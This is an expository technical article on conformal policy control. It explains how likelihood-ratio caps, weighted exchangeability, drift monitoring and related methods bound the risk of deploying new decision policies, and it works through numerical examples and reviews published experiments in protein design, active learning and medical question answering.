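Suppose this happens with α = 0.10 and the other records unchanged. The optimised policy's estimated risk is 0.031 from the records alone and 0.086 with the allowance for the unseen action. That is below α, and every smaller β passes too, so the algorithm removes the cap. The optimised policy then runs at its true risk of 0.151, about one and a half times the tolerance. The upward search doesn't prevent this, because the risk of B is too low to stop it before it reaches C.

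The next table works out the other possibilities.

| Violations in the ten C records | Probability | β̂ | Share of C | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | no cap | 60% | 0.151 |
| 1 | 27% | 10 | 20% | 0.102 |
| 2 | 30% | 4.7 | 11% | 0.090 |
| 3 | 20% | 3.1 | 8% | 0.086 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 2.3 or less | 7% or less | 0.080 or less |

The average true risk over these cases is 0.098, just within the tolerance, so the method's guarantee holds on average. However, 38 per cent of logs lead to a policy whose risk exceeds the tolerance, in most cases only slightly. The operator cannot tell from the corrected risk which row applies.

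The effective sample size gives some warning of poor coverage. The statistician Leslie Kish defined it as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) interprets it as the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) uses it to measure how much unequal weights increase the variation in results from one dataset to another. The 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 1,000 for the safe policy, about 160 at β = 4.7, and 27 for the optimised policy. If the cap disappeared on the basis of 27 effective records, an operator would have reason to collect more records before deploying.

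More data would help a great deal. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, 100 would be of C. The optimised policy would pass only if at most ten of those were violations, which has a probability of about 0.6 per cent. These calculations are for single actions, and for a policy that acts many times in a row, the log would have to cover whole episodes.

### How anyone knows that the first policy is safe

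Prinster and colleagues note that the operator can easily check whether the safe policy passes calibration, but this checks its recorded risk, while the theorem's assumption concerns its true risk. With 1,000 records and α = 0.05, a policy with a true risk of 0.06 would pass about 8 per cent of the time. A long record of use gives better evidence, and an operator who wants more certainty can apply the stricter binomial test. The evidence still covers only measured losses, so a laboratory that has recorded failed expression for years may have no evidence about whether its proteins are toxic.

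In the first round, wrongly assuming that the safe policy's risk is within the tolerance α matters mainly when calibration fails and that policy stays in use. If its true risk is 0.06 and α = 0.05, calibration will fail about 92 per cent of the time.

Prinster and colleagues suggest a loose α when the baseline's failure rate is poorly known, but this also lets the new policy depart much further from the old one. Suppose a laboratory knows only that its old model fails between 5 and 15 per cent of the time, and it sets α at 0.15 to be sure. If the old model in fact fails 5 per cent of the time, the search will use the extra tolerance, and the constrained policy may fail three times as often as the old one. With 1,000 records and a weighted risk of 0.05, M could be about 118 at this α, compared with 11 at an α of 0.06. The laboratory could instead estimate the old model's failure rate from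 the training portion of the log and set a tighter α, without using the calibration records.

A policy that is safe because it rarely tries anything new will produce few records of the actions that a better policy would need. If an operator is confident that the safe policy's risk is well below the tolerance α, they can use the margin to record a wider range of actions. For example, if the safe policy's true risk is 0.02 and α is 0.05, the operator could let the optimised policy choose 3 per cent of actions. Even if every one of them failed, the risk of the mixture would be 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.049. The mixture can then serve as the safe policy for calibration, and it gives some probability to every action the optimised policy might take. In the three-action example, it would raise the expected number of C records in 1,000 from ten to about 28.

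## Exchangeability: when past records can stand in for future cases

Conformal calibration assumes that the new case is equally likely to be any one of a pool of cases. Changing the policy breaks this assumption. In the two-edit protein example, the safe policy makes bold edits 10 per cent of the time and the optimised policy 50 per cent. Suppose nine records and one new case together contain nine cautious edits and one bold one. If the safe policy produced all ten, the probability that the new case is the bold edit is 1/10. If the optimised policy produced the new case, that probability is 1/2, so a calibration that treated all ten alike would give the bold edit a fifth of its proper weight.

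### Weighted exchangeability

Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed that a weaker condition is enough. Cases are weighted exchangeable if their joint probability has the form

w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁),

where g stays the same when the cases trade places. Equal weight functions give ordinary exchangeability. After a policy change, the weight function is 1 for every record and the likelihood ratio for the new case. Someone who knows the ratio can then work out the probability that any case in the pool came last, which is its own ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. In the pool above, the bold edit has a ratio of 5 and the nine cautious edits have 0.56 each, which also add up to 5, so the probability is 1/2.

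Prediction intervals use the same weights. For the ten unfolding temperatures, the ordinary 80 per cent interval had a half-width of 3.1 degrees. Suppose the three largest errors came from large proteins and the other seven from small ones. Large proteins are now more common, so each has three times the weight of a small one. If the next protein is also large, the total weight is 7 for the small proteins, 9 for the three large ones and 3 for the next protein, or 19. The interval must include errors with at least 80 per cent of that weight, which is 15.2. Errors up to 3.1 degrees have a total weight of 13, and those up to 4.0 degrees have 16, so the half-width becomes 4.0 degrees. If each large protein had ten times the weight of a small one, the ten records would have only 79 per cent of the total weight, and the interval would be infinite.

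Tibshirani and colleagues assume that the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome does not. Switching to a new policy fits this assumption if the action counts as part of the input.

### When the records shape the next policy

In protein design, the likelihood ratio can depend on the records, because a laboratory trains a model on its results and uses that model to propose the next sequences. Swapping a record with the next case would change the training data and therefore the model. Fannjiang and colleagues (2022) named this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design*, and extended weighted conformal prediction to one round of it. Their method computes each case's weight using the model that the laboratory would have trained if that case had been the new one.

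Suppose one bold edit in the records succeeded by luck. The model trained on these records proposes bold edits half the time, but if the next case had replaced that record in the training data, it would have proposed them only 20 per cent of the time. A calculation that treats the policy as fixed gives the record a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, but the correct weight is 0.2/0.1 = 2. Because the record is a success, the larger weight makes the new policy look safer than it is.

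Conformal policy control avoids this problem in the first round by training the optimised policy on separate data. The ordering-based weights from the 2024 paper by Prinster, Stanton and colleagues extend the correction to any number of later rounds, and in principle to any joint distribution for which the operator can compute the relative probabilities of the orderings. Operators can compute these probabilities for their own policies, but not for an unforeseen change in the world. In practice, conformal policy control replaces the ordering-based weights with a mixture approximation.

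### Predicting an outcome under a fixed policy

For a fixed new policy and a new context, Taufiq and colleagues' method returns an interval that should contain the outcome with, say, 90 per cent probability. It weights each record by the probability of its outcome under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one, averaging over the actions each policy might take. In the protein example, a failure has a weight of 0.225/0.085 = 2.6 and a success a weight of 0.85. These weights depend on how actions lead to outcomes, which Taufiq and colleagues estimate with a model.

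In a simulation with four actions, 5,000 calibration records and a target of 90 per cent, the share of outcomes inside ordinary conformal intervals fell from 90 to 85 per cent as the new policy moved away from the old one. The weighted intervals stayed at 90 or 91 per cent, while their average width grew from 9.1 to 10.0. Intervals drawn directly from the estimated outcome model contained only 87 per cent of outcomes at the largest shift, although the weighted intervals took their weights from the same model. On data about website recommendations, ordinary intervals contained too many outcomes, up to 96 per cent, so ignoring a policy change can also make intervals wider than necessary.

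*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2023) draws a subsample of the log that resembles data from the new policy, then applies ordinary conformal prediction to it.

These intervals are valid for a policy fixed before anyone looked at the calibration data. Suppose an operator compares ten candidates with the same distribution of losses, using nine separate records for each. The largest of a candidate's nine losses is a valid 90 per cent upper bound on its next loss. But if the operator deploys the candidate with the lowest bound, the next loss will exceed that bound 27 per cent of the time. If the candidates shared records, the excess would usually be smaller, but the 90 per cent guarantee would still not apply. Prinster and colleagues attribute the failure to an extra dependence between the records and the policy, which the weights do not account for.

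Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, address this problem by splitting the data. Their method builds a prediction set for each action and chooses the action whose set has the best worst-case outcome. This rule tends to pick actions whose sets are too optimistic, so having a valid set for every action is not enough. They therefore learn the decision rule on one part of the log, fix it, and calibrate on another part, using only the records in which the logged action matches the rule's choice. They weight each matching record by one divided by the probability of its logged action.

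The guarantee assumes that the records are independent and come from one distribution, and that the logging policy, which chose the actions in the log, is known. In a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, where the logging policy emailed two thirds of them at random, the sets contained close to the intended share of outcomes. A method that ignored the email's effect was more cautious than necessary and guaranteed less utility. The matching step would need far more data if there were many actions. For example, if the logging policy chose evenly among ten actions, only about a tenth of the calibration records would match.

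### Contexts that drift

Even with exact likelihood ratios, the risk can change when the mix of contexts changes. In the earlier system, where half the cases never fail and half follow the three-action example, correct calibration at a tolerance of 0.05 gave a β of about 4.6 and a risk of 0.045. If the three-action cases later make up 80 per cent of all cases, the same policy has a risk of 0.072.

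The operator can correct for this without any new outcomes, as long as each kind of context still leads to the same results. The operator counts the new contexts and gives hard records 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times their former weight and easy ones 0.4 times. Calibrating on the 2,000 old records with these adjusted weights gives a β of about 0.92 and lowers the risk to 0.046. This correction would not help if the actions themselves had become more dangerous, for instance because the laboratory had switched to a cell type that expresses fewer proteins.

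Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, use such weights in a search for better treatments. They require that a treatment not do worse than the standard of care by more than a chosen margin. Nobody observes how a patient who received another treatment would have done under the standard one, so they use old records to compute a conformal bound on that outcome. If the records come from one hospital and the search takes place at another with older patients, they reweight the records by age.

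The proposed remedy depends on whether the change is sudden or gradual. After a sudden change, the search pauses while the investigators observe new patients and recalculate the weights. During gradual drift, older records receive less weight over time, and every other patient receives the standard treatment to keep the records current. The drawback of this second remedy is that half the patients no longer contribute to the search.

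Avery and colleagues assume that the weights are correct and that the investigators detect any change at once. In simulations that permitted a violation rate of 0.1, the rate stayed below this limit when the weights followed the change. When the algorithm ignored a sudden change, the bounds were no longer guaranteed, and an early change did the most damage.

Barber and colleagues (2023) give an upper bound on the harm from imperfect weights. An interval's probability of containing the truth falls short of its target by at most a sum over the records. Each record adds its share of the total weight, multiplied by how much the distribution of the prediction errors would change if that record and the new case traded places. If 90 per cent of the weight is on records for which the exchange makes no difference, and the change for the rest is at most 0.3, the shortfall is at most 0.03. Avery and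 colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the bound before running the search, because it depends on outcomes that are not yet available.

### Monitoring for drift

Prinster and colleagues suggest recalibrating when contexts shift, and using conformal martingales to detect the shift. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) develops these martingales for monitoring deployed systems. For each new case, the monitor computes a p-value, the share of cases so far that are at least as unusual as the new one. As long as the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor places imaginary bets that the p-values are not spread evenly.

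For example, it could start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 1.5 whenever a p-value is below 0.5, and halve it otherwise. Without drift, the expected stake remains 1, and an alarm set to go off when the stake reaches 100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever doing so. If drift puts 80 per cent of the p-values below 0.5, the stake reaches 100 after about 25 cases. By then, the system has handled those cases under a limit that may no longer be appropriate.

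An ordinary martingale would also react when the operator changes the policy. The weighted version in *WATCH* accounts for shifts the operator knows about, so an alarm indicates something unexpected. Returning to the safe policy after an alarm makes sense only if the drift has not made that policy unsafe too.

### Prompts that the operator changes

In Prinster and colleagues' sequence-design experiment, the contexts are prompts, each an existing sequence that the model tries to improve. By design, the prompts can differ from round to round, so they do not come from one fixed distribution. The pseudocode accounts for this in the likelihood ratio, which divides the new policy's probability of a recorded sequence, given the current prompts, by the safe policy's probability of that sequence, given the original prompts. A change of prompts therefore counts as part of the change of policy.

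This treatment is reasonable because the loss in the experiment depends only on the sequence. An infeasible sequence is infeasible whichever prompt led to it. A medical answer can be right for one question and wrong for another, so the weights for a chatbot would have to account for the questions separately. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well the method works when contexts change for reasons outside the operator's control.

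### Logging probabilities that have to be estimated

Errors in estimated logging probabilities cause errors in the weights. In the two-edit example, suppose an analyst estimates that the old policy made bold edits 12 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent. A bold record's weight for the optimised policy then drops from 5 to 4.2, and the estimated risk, normalised by the total weight, drops from 0.225 to 0.207.

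Taufiq and colleagues show that a prediction interval's probability of containing the outcome falls below its target by at most half the average absolute error in the weights, extending a result by Lei and Candès (2021) for shifts in the inputs. With the edits as inputs, the misestimate above gives a bound of 0.047, so an interval meant to contain the outcome with 90 per cent probability might do so with only about 85 per cent. Most of the bound comes from the rare bold edits, where a small error in the probability changes the ratio a lot.

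*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) reduces the dependence on estimated probabilities by adding a second model. Its method decides who should receive a treatment when outcomes are either good or bad. A treatment harms someone if their outcome is bad with it and would have been good without it. The method keeps the probability of treating and harming a person at or below α.

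No record shows the same person's outcome both with and without treatment. The method therefore counts a treated person with a bad outcome, or an untreated person with a good one, as possibly harmed. It selects calibration records from whichever group gives the tighter limit for people with similar characteristics. A new person receives the treatment only if the evidence against harm is strong enough.

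In a randomised experiment, the treatment probabilities are known, and the guarantee holds for any number of records. When the probabilities are estimated, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if either the model of past treatment decisions or the model of outcomes is correct. In simulations where both models were wrong, the method moderately exceeded the tolerance of 0.05.

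Jin and Egami also applied the method to an experiment that used ChatGPT to try to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 after the conversation, and the tolerance for harm was 2.5 per cent. Treating all 667 people in the test group gave an estimated harm rate of 3.9 per cent. The method selected 605 of them for treatment, with an estimated harm rate of 2.5 per cent, and the estimated share of good outcomes fell only from 27 to 25 per cent. These harm estimates are deliberately pessimistic, but their standard errors are about one percentage point, so this test alone cannot confirm that the true harm rate was within the tolerance.

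### Hidden factors behind past decisions

Jin and Egami's guarantee, like that of Taufiq and colleagues, assumes no unmeasured confounding. This assumption fails if the doctor bases prescriptions on frailty but does not record it. Suppose half the patients are frail, and a strong drug fails for 10 per cent of robust patients and 50 per cent of frail ones. If the doctor prescribes it only to robust patients, the drug's failure rate in the log is 10 per cent, however many records there are. A new policy that gave the drug to everyone would fail 30 per cent of the time.

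A person can introduce a hidden factor even when software chooses the actions. If a chemist discards a protein model's proposals that seem unpromising, the laboratory's records reflect the chemist's choices as well as the model's, but the likelihood ratios account only for the model's. The laboratory could log the chemist's assessment as part of the context, or test a random share of the proposals without screening.

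When neither is possible, sensitivity analysis offers partial protection. The analyst assumes a limit on how strongly a hidden factor could have affected past decisions and widens the intervals to allow for it. The analyst cannot tell from the records whether the assumed limit is right.

### An environment that reacts

Importance weights change how much each recorded action counts, but not its recorded consequences. Suppose a navigation service sends 10 per cent of its drivers down a side street, and 5 per cent of those drivers arrive late. If a new policy sent half of all drivers that way, the reweighted records would still predict that 5 per cent of them would be late, but the extra traffic would probably jam the street. Jin and Egami rule out such effects by assuming that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Similar problems arise when spammers adapt to a new filter,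 or when bacteria become resistant to a drug that doctors prescribe more often.

An operator who expects a reaction can approach the new policy in small steps, with a low β at first and fresh records before each increase. The older records describe the street when it was emptier, so pooling them with the new ones at full weight would make the next step look too safe. Even small steps do not restore the guarantee, since each one relies on outcomes from the step before. (When an action changes the next state within the same episode, the problem becomes one of reinforcement learning.)

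### Outcomes that the log records badly

The guarantee applies to the losses in the log, whatever they measure. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 bold edits and 40 fail, but the staff record all the successes and only half of the failures. The log then shows 20 failures in 80 results, an apparent failure rate of 25 per cent. If the laboratory knows how many edits it tried, it can count each missing result as a failure and recover the true rate of 40 per cent. When some of the missing results were successes, this rule overstates the risk and makes β lower than necessary, which is safer than making it too high.

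Wrong labels are harder to handle because nothing in the log marks them. If the staff recorded a third of all failures as successes, whatever the action, a policy with a measured risk of 0.05 would have a true risk of 0.075. The laboratory could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of records more carefully, then calibrate at a tolerance of 0.033 instead of 0.05. If errors are more common for some actions than for others, the laboratory needs a separate check for each kind of action, since the new policy may more often choose those with the least reliable labels.

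### Calibration records that the model has already seen

A model trained on the calibration records can appear safe because it has memorised them. Suppose every sequence in the two-edit example is unique. The new model makes bold edits half the time but has learned to avoid almost all the recorded failures, so those failures have weights close to zero. The corrected risk, which is mainly the allowance for the unseen action, is about 0.006, and with a tolerance of 0.1 the algorithm removes the cap. But nearly all the sequences the model will propose are new. Its bold edits still fail 40 per cent of the time, and its true risk is 0.225.

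Separating the data prevents this. In the conspiracy-belief study, Jin and Egami used 40 per cent of participants for training, 40 per cent for calibration and 20 per cent for testing.

A random split of individual records may not be enough in protein engineering, where laboratories often test many close variants of one sequence. A model trained on some variants has learned a good deal about the others. The laboratory can keep each family of variants on one side of the split, but then the families, rather than the individual records, must be exchangeable, and 1,000 records from 20 families provide far less evidence than 1,000 unrelated ones.

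## What the experiments found

Prinster and colleagues report four experiments. In three, conformal policy control limits an agent's choice of actions. The fourth tests generalised conformal risk control, without a policy, by removing doubtful claims from medical answers.

| Experiment | What calibration sets | Tolerance | Scale | Origin of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence design | Cap on the policy | Several, with gains above 0.6 | Model with 14 million parameters, 20 rounds | Artificial rule about neighbouring tokens |
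| Active learning | Cap on the policy | 0.2 | 48 initial records, 10 steps | Artificial rule added to real datasets |
| Bayesian optimisation | Cap on the policy | 0.4 | Two dimensions | Artificial forbidden region |
| Medical answers | Confidence threshold for claims | 0.005 to 0.10 | About 4,850 questions, 25 random splits | Claims that a language model judged false |

### Sequence design with a small language model

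The most demanding test imitates protein engineering with Ehrlich functions, artificial scoring rules that have some of the structure of real protein design. In this version, a sequence has 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, and its score depends on how completely it contains four hidden motifs, each made of four tokens at fixed distances from one another. The score is the product of one term per motif, so one poor motif lowers the whole score. Sequences that contain certain pairs of adjacent tokens are infeasible, like proteins that cells cannot express, and score minus infinity.

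To build the safe policy, Prinster and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates candidate sequences and keeps the better ones. They started from one feasible sequence and ran ten rounds of 10,000 candidates, which produced about 100,000 scored sequences. They selected pairs in which an edit of at most nine tokens had raised the score. They then trained a 14-million-parameter version of the Pythia language model on these pairs to turn the worse sequence into the better one.

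The optimised policy came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the one with the higher score. In each of 20 rounds, the model proposed changes to ten existing sequences, including the eight highest-scoring so far, and the results became data for further training.

Without control, the share of infeasible samples quickly rose above 80 per cent. Even small errors can produce such a rate. A sequence of 32 tokens has 31 neighbouring pairs, and if each had an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking the rule, about 80 per cent of sequences would be infeasible. Conformal policy control limited the infeasibility rate, and scores still improved from round to round. At tolerances above 0.6, the controlled policy did slightly better than the uncontrolled one.

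However, the uncontrolled policy was a weak baseline. Prinster and colleagues chose DPO because earlier work had found that it produces more infeasible sequences than other fine-tuning methods, which made it a hard case for risk control. The constraint is also unusually easy to learn. Only 1,024 pairs of neighbours are possible, and the 100,000 initial sequences contain about three million pairs. A filter that rejected any pair never seen in a feasible sequence might prevent most failures without calibration. A general method would still be useful for real proteins, which follow no such simple rule, but the researchers did not compare conformal policy control with a filter built for the task.

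The tolerances are also loose. A laboratory that declares α = 0.6 accepts 60 failures in every 100 proposals. The relation between the number of records and the largest weight M implies that the same log supports an M about 28 times as large at α = 0.6 as at α = 0.05, if the weighted risk uses up the same share of the tolerance. Success at 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that the method could improve much on the safe policy at 0.05.

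### Why less risk can bring more reward

Control can increase reward only because the optimised policy is imperfect. If that policy had the highest expected reward, every capped version of it would earn the same or less. But it learned from limited data, and in this task each infeasible proposal uses up an evaluation and earns nothing.

Suppose a laboratory can test 100 sequences per round. If 80 of the uncontrolled policy's proposals are infeasible, 20 get a score. If one in ten of those beats the best sequence so far, the round produces two improvements. A controlled policy with an infeasibility rate of 60 per cent gets scores for 40 proposals, so it matches the uncontrolled policy if one in 20 of them is an improvement. With a rate of 10 per cent, 90 proposals get a score, and one in 45 would have to be an improvement. But a policy that fails so rarely may have to stay very close to the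 safe one, and fewer than one in 45 of its feasible proposals may be improvements. This could explain why Prinster and colleagues report the gain at loose tolerances. A gain in one round can also carry over to the next, because good sequences become starting points and training data.

The gain would disappear if a program could check feasibility before the laboratory made anything, because the operator could then discard infeasible proposals and draw more. The gain would be small if the optimised policy rarely failed. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, preventing every failure would raise the number of useful results by only about 5 per cent.

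An infeasible sequence can never score well in the Ehrlich task, but in other applications an action can break the constraint and still earn a high reward. If users of a medical chatbot prefer confident false answers to cautious true ones, for example, limiting false answers would lower the measured reward.

### Choosing which records to label

In active learning, a model chooses the examples it will learn from, with the aim of needing fewer of them. Prinster and colleagues used three public datasets:

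- 8,192 records of a robot arm's joint angles and the position of its tip
- 1,503 measurements of the noise from sections of an aircraft wing
- 33,005 records from a survey of medical care in the United States

A fifth of each dataset was set aside for testing. The learner began with 48 records, about 38 for training and ten for calibration, and then chose ten more, one at a time. Each new record was equally likely to go into the training set or the calibration set.

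The optimised policy favoured records whose outcomes the model was least certain about. At the setting used, it was about 22,000 times as likely to choose the most uncertain record as the least uncertain one. The safe policy drew from the same distribution as the initial records, with a mild preference for typical ones.

None of these datasets had a safety constraint, so Prinster and colleagues built one. They measured how closely each record followed the main pattern of variation in the data (its first principal component). Records that followed the pattern were probably feasible, and unusual ones probably were not. A policy that seeks uncertainty tends to pick unusual records, so the constraint conflicts with it by design.

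With a tolerance of 0.2, conformal policy control kept the violation rate at the target while the model's error on the test records fell, in some cases below the error without control. Part of this benefit may arise because infeasible records had noisier labels than feasible ones, so a policy that avoided them collected cleaner data. The model was a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, a form of linear regression that is most uncertain about records with extreme features. If the true relationship is curved, fitting a straight line to those records can worsen predictions for ordinary ones, so the uncontrolled policy may have chosen data poorly even without the difference in label noise.

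The difficulty of the task also depends on the tolerance, α. The feasibility formula makes about half of the records infeasible at α = 0.2 but only about a quarter at α = 0.1. Repeating the experiment at a stricter tolerance would therefore not show how well the method works under a stricter limit on the same task.

The published settings don't quite fit the reported result. If the initial sampling works as the appendix describes, no record is more than 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as any other. Since half of the records are infeasible, the safe policy's violation rate would be about 0.33 even in the most favourable case, well above the theorem's maximum of 0.2. Calibration fails if two or more of the ten calibration records are violations, which would happen in about nine runs out of ten at a true rate of 0.33. The agent would then keep using the safe policy even though its violation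 rate is above the limit. The experiment may have favoured typical records more strongly than the appendix states. Prinster and colleagues have released their code, so others can check this.

### Adding control to a standard optimiser

The simulated search described earlier used a test surface called the Townsend function. Its standard optimiser met the tolerance of 0.4 only with conformal policy control. The optimiser modelled the surface with a Gaussian process and the forbidden region with a classifier, and favoured points with a large expected improvement. The search used three temperatures, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Without control, the violation rate in early rounds fell slightly as the temperature dropped.

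With control, the rate was well below the limit, so being less cautious might have allowed a faster search. The reward still held up, possibly because the optimiser wasted fewer evaluations on forbidden points.

Prinster and colleagues placed the safe policy mostly inside the permitted region but away from the best point, to represent a safe but mediocre start. The policy drew points from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about a sixth of the search area's width. The result may depend on that choice. If the best point were four standard deviations from the distribution's centre, the safe policy's density there would be about 3,000 times lower than at the centre, and the cap could keep the search away from it for many rounds.

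### Removing false claims from medical answers

MedLFQA is a collection of health questions from four existing benchmarks, each with a reference answer. An earlier group had used GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer the questions and GPT-4o to split the answers into single claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged whether the reference answer supported each claim. Prinster and colleagues removed from these answers every claim whose confidence score fell below a threshold. In the main test, the scores came from a language model's assessment of its own claims. The loss was again the share of remaining claims that were false, and the reward was the share of true claims that remained.

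The researchers calibrated the threshold on 70 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest. They did this at 20 tolerances from 0.005 to 0.10 and averaged the results over 25 random splits. The average share of false claims never exceeded the tolerance. They also compared the method with Learn Then Test and with ordinary conformal risk control, which they applied to losses adjusted case by case so that the losses could only fall. Neither alternative kept more of the true claims, and both often kept far fewer.

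This is the only one of the four experiments with strict tolerances, and it had plenty of data to support them. With about 3,400 calibration answers, the allowance for the unseen case adds only 0.0003 to the estimated risk. But the answers were already written and every record had the same weight, so the experiment did not test the cap or the likelihood ratios. The labels are also imperfect, because GPT-3.5-Turbo judged its own answers and language models had written many of the reference answers. An answer with all its claims removed counts as having no false claims, so the share of false claims means little without the share of true claims kept.

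Guo and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,000 random splits and counted how often the false share stayed within the tolerance. Generalised conformal risk control did not keep it there with high probability, which is consistent with a guarantee on the average. Learn Then Test did, but it was much more cautious.

### What the three policy tests leave out

All three tests of policy control used approximate weights instead of the exact ones in the theorem. Prinster and colleagues report that violations were still under control, so the approximations seem to have been good enough for these tasks. But they do not compare the approximate weights with exact ones. The worst-case allowance for the unseen action may have compensated for errors elsewhere, and it might not do so in a harder task.

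Each test also treats actions as self-contained, so no action changes the state for the next. The language model writes 32 tokens in a row, but the environment doesn't respond between them, and the finished sequence gets a single score. After each round, the agent collects new records and can calibrate on them. None of the tests uses a standard benchmark for offline reinforcement learning.

### Later work

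A search in December 2026 found no independent replication of these experiments and no published review or detailed criticism of the method. It also found no test of the likelihood-ratio cap on a larger language model or on a language-model agent that uses tools.

Guo and colleagues wrote the closest follow-up, and three of the four also worked on the original paper. They aim for a high-probability guarantee, which requires a safety margin. To set it, they multiply each record's contribution to the estimation error by a random number, add up the results for each candidate setting and keep the largest total. Repeating this many times shows how far the data might understate the risk of the worst-estimated candidate. They use a high quantile of these largest totals as the margin, add it to every risk estimate and accept only settings that still meet the tolerance. Because the margin covers all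 the candidates at once, it also guards against the optimiser's curse. The guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

They compared this method with conformal policy control's search rule on two tasks where risk can rise or fall as the setting increases. In one, a simulated investor chose among six assets, and the risk was the probability of picking the worst one. The other used SafetyBench, a set of about 11,400 multiple-choice safety questions, and the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has about 100 times as many parameters as the Pythia model. A separate classifier estimated how likely each proposed answer was to be correct, and the system declined to answer when this estimate fell below a calibrated threshold. The tolerance was 0.1 in both tasks, and on SafetyBench it applied to the error rate among answered questions.

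The high-probability method had the lowest risk in both tasks, as expected from a rule with an extra margin. The SafetyBench test gives limited evidence of how conformal policy control would work on a model of that size, because it controlled when the system declined to answer and did not cap likelihood ratios. The successive policies were also eleven saved versions of the model from a single training run, so the calibration results did not affect later training.

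Guo and colleagues also ran tests on breast cancer diagnosis, with a limit of 0.04 on the rate of missed cancers. In this problem, the risk could only fall as the setting rose, so conformal policy control with their Sinkhorn weights was identical to their method for controlling average risk. Over 500 runs, it kept the average rate of missed cancers below the limit from the start, with only 50 initial records for training and calibration combined. A version with ordinary importance weights needed much more data to get below the limit. This supports the conformal approach in a small problem, though with different weights from those in the original experiments.

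Other researchers have cited the method without testing it. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, consider when to replace a deployed policy with a newly trained one. They schedule updates in advance and limit the expected number of updates that make performance worse. Conformal policy control limits the risk of a single new policy, so the two methods could complement each other. *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies conformal ideas to the clipping limits used in training, and lists conformal policy control as a method for limiting safety losses at deployment. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses ordinary conformal risk control to decide when a filter should override a language model's choice of tokens. Its calibrated loss counts safe responses that the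 filter disrupts, so the guarantee limits needless interventions but does not limit harmful outputs.

Other conformal methods have had more extensive tests on language models. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) evaluates a different form of risk control on models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Its experiments cover eight benchmarks and include one in which the model keeps learning during the test. Guo and colleagues suggest safe exploration in reinforcement learning for future work.

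## Where the method is weak in offline reinforcement learning

Prinster and colleagues assume that contexts come from the same distribution whichever policy is running. A protein model, for example, receives the same starting proteins however much it edits them. In offline reinforcement learning, decisions come in sequences, and the policy's earlier actions affect the later contexts, usually called states. Prinster and colleagues do not analyse that setting, so the following account of why the guarantee weakens there is an inference from their definitions and theorem.

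### States that depend on earlier actions

Suppose a hospital treats each patient for two days. On the first day, the safe policy gives a strong drug to 10 per cent of patients and a mild drug to the rest, while the new policy gives the strong drug to half. Of the patients who take the strong drug, 60 per cent are weak the next day, compared with 10 per cent of those who take the mild one. On the second day, both policies give the same treatment, which harms 30 per cent of weak patients and 2 per cent of the others.

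| | Safe policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong drug on the first day | 10% | 50% |
| Weak on the second day | 15% | 35% |
| Harmed on the second day | 6.2% | 11.8% |

An operator might weight each second-day record by the likelihood ratio of the second-day action. The policies agree on that day, so every record gets a weight of 1. The estimated risk of the new policy is then 0.062. With a tolerance of 0.1, the operator would deploy the new policy, although its true risk is 0.118.

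The correct weight for a record of state s and action a on a given day is

(dₜ(s) / d₀(s)) × (πₜ(a | s) / π₀(a | s)),

where d₀(s) and dₜ(s) are the probabilities of meeting state s on that day under the safe policy and the new one. For single decisions, the two probabilities are equal and their ratio disappears. Here the ratio is 0.35/0.15 = 2.33 for weak patients and 0.65/0.85 = 0.76 for the others, and including it gives the right risk of 0.118.

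The operator cannot calculate this ratio from the two policies alone, because it also depends on how patients respond to the drugs. Conformal policy control requires that the agent know each candidate policy's exact action distribution and that nothing else change. In a sequence of decisions, the distribution of states changes too, even if the environment follows the same rules as before.

Capping the likelihood ratio at each step does not solve the problem. On the second day, the new policy already acts exactly as the safe policy would, so a cap would not change its actions, yet its risk is still almost twice as high. This can happen because the safe policy's risk of 0.062 is an average over the states it usually reaches. For the same reason, an operator who switches back to the safe policy halfway through an episode cannot assume that the rest of the episode will be safe.

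The exact weights based on orderings do not help either if each step counts as a separate record. When whole cases are swapped, the unknown probabilities of their outcomes cancel. But swapping the first two steps of an episode changes which state followed which, so the unknown transition probabilities remain in the calculation. Only whole episodes are exchangeable, so a log of 1,000 episodes with 100 steps each provides 1,000 exchangeable cases, even though it contains 100,000 decisions.

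### Weights that multiply

Treating each episode as a single case does account for the shift in states. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. The starting state and the environment contribute the same factors under both policies, so they cancel. For an episode of H steps, that leaves a weight of

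(πₜ(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁)) × … × (πₜ(a_H | s_H) / π₀(a_H | s_H)).

In the hospital example, this gives a weight of 5 to patients who took the strong drug and 0.56 to the others, and the weighted records again give a risk of 0.118.

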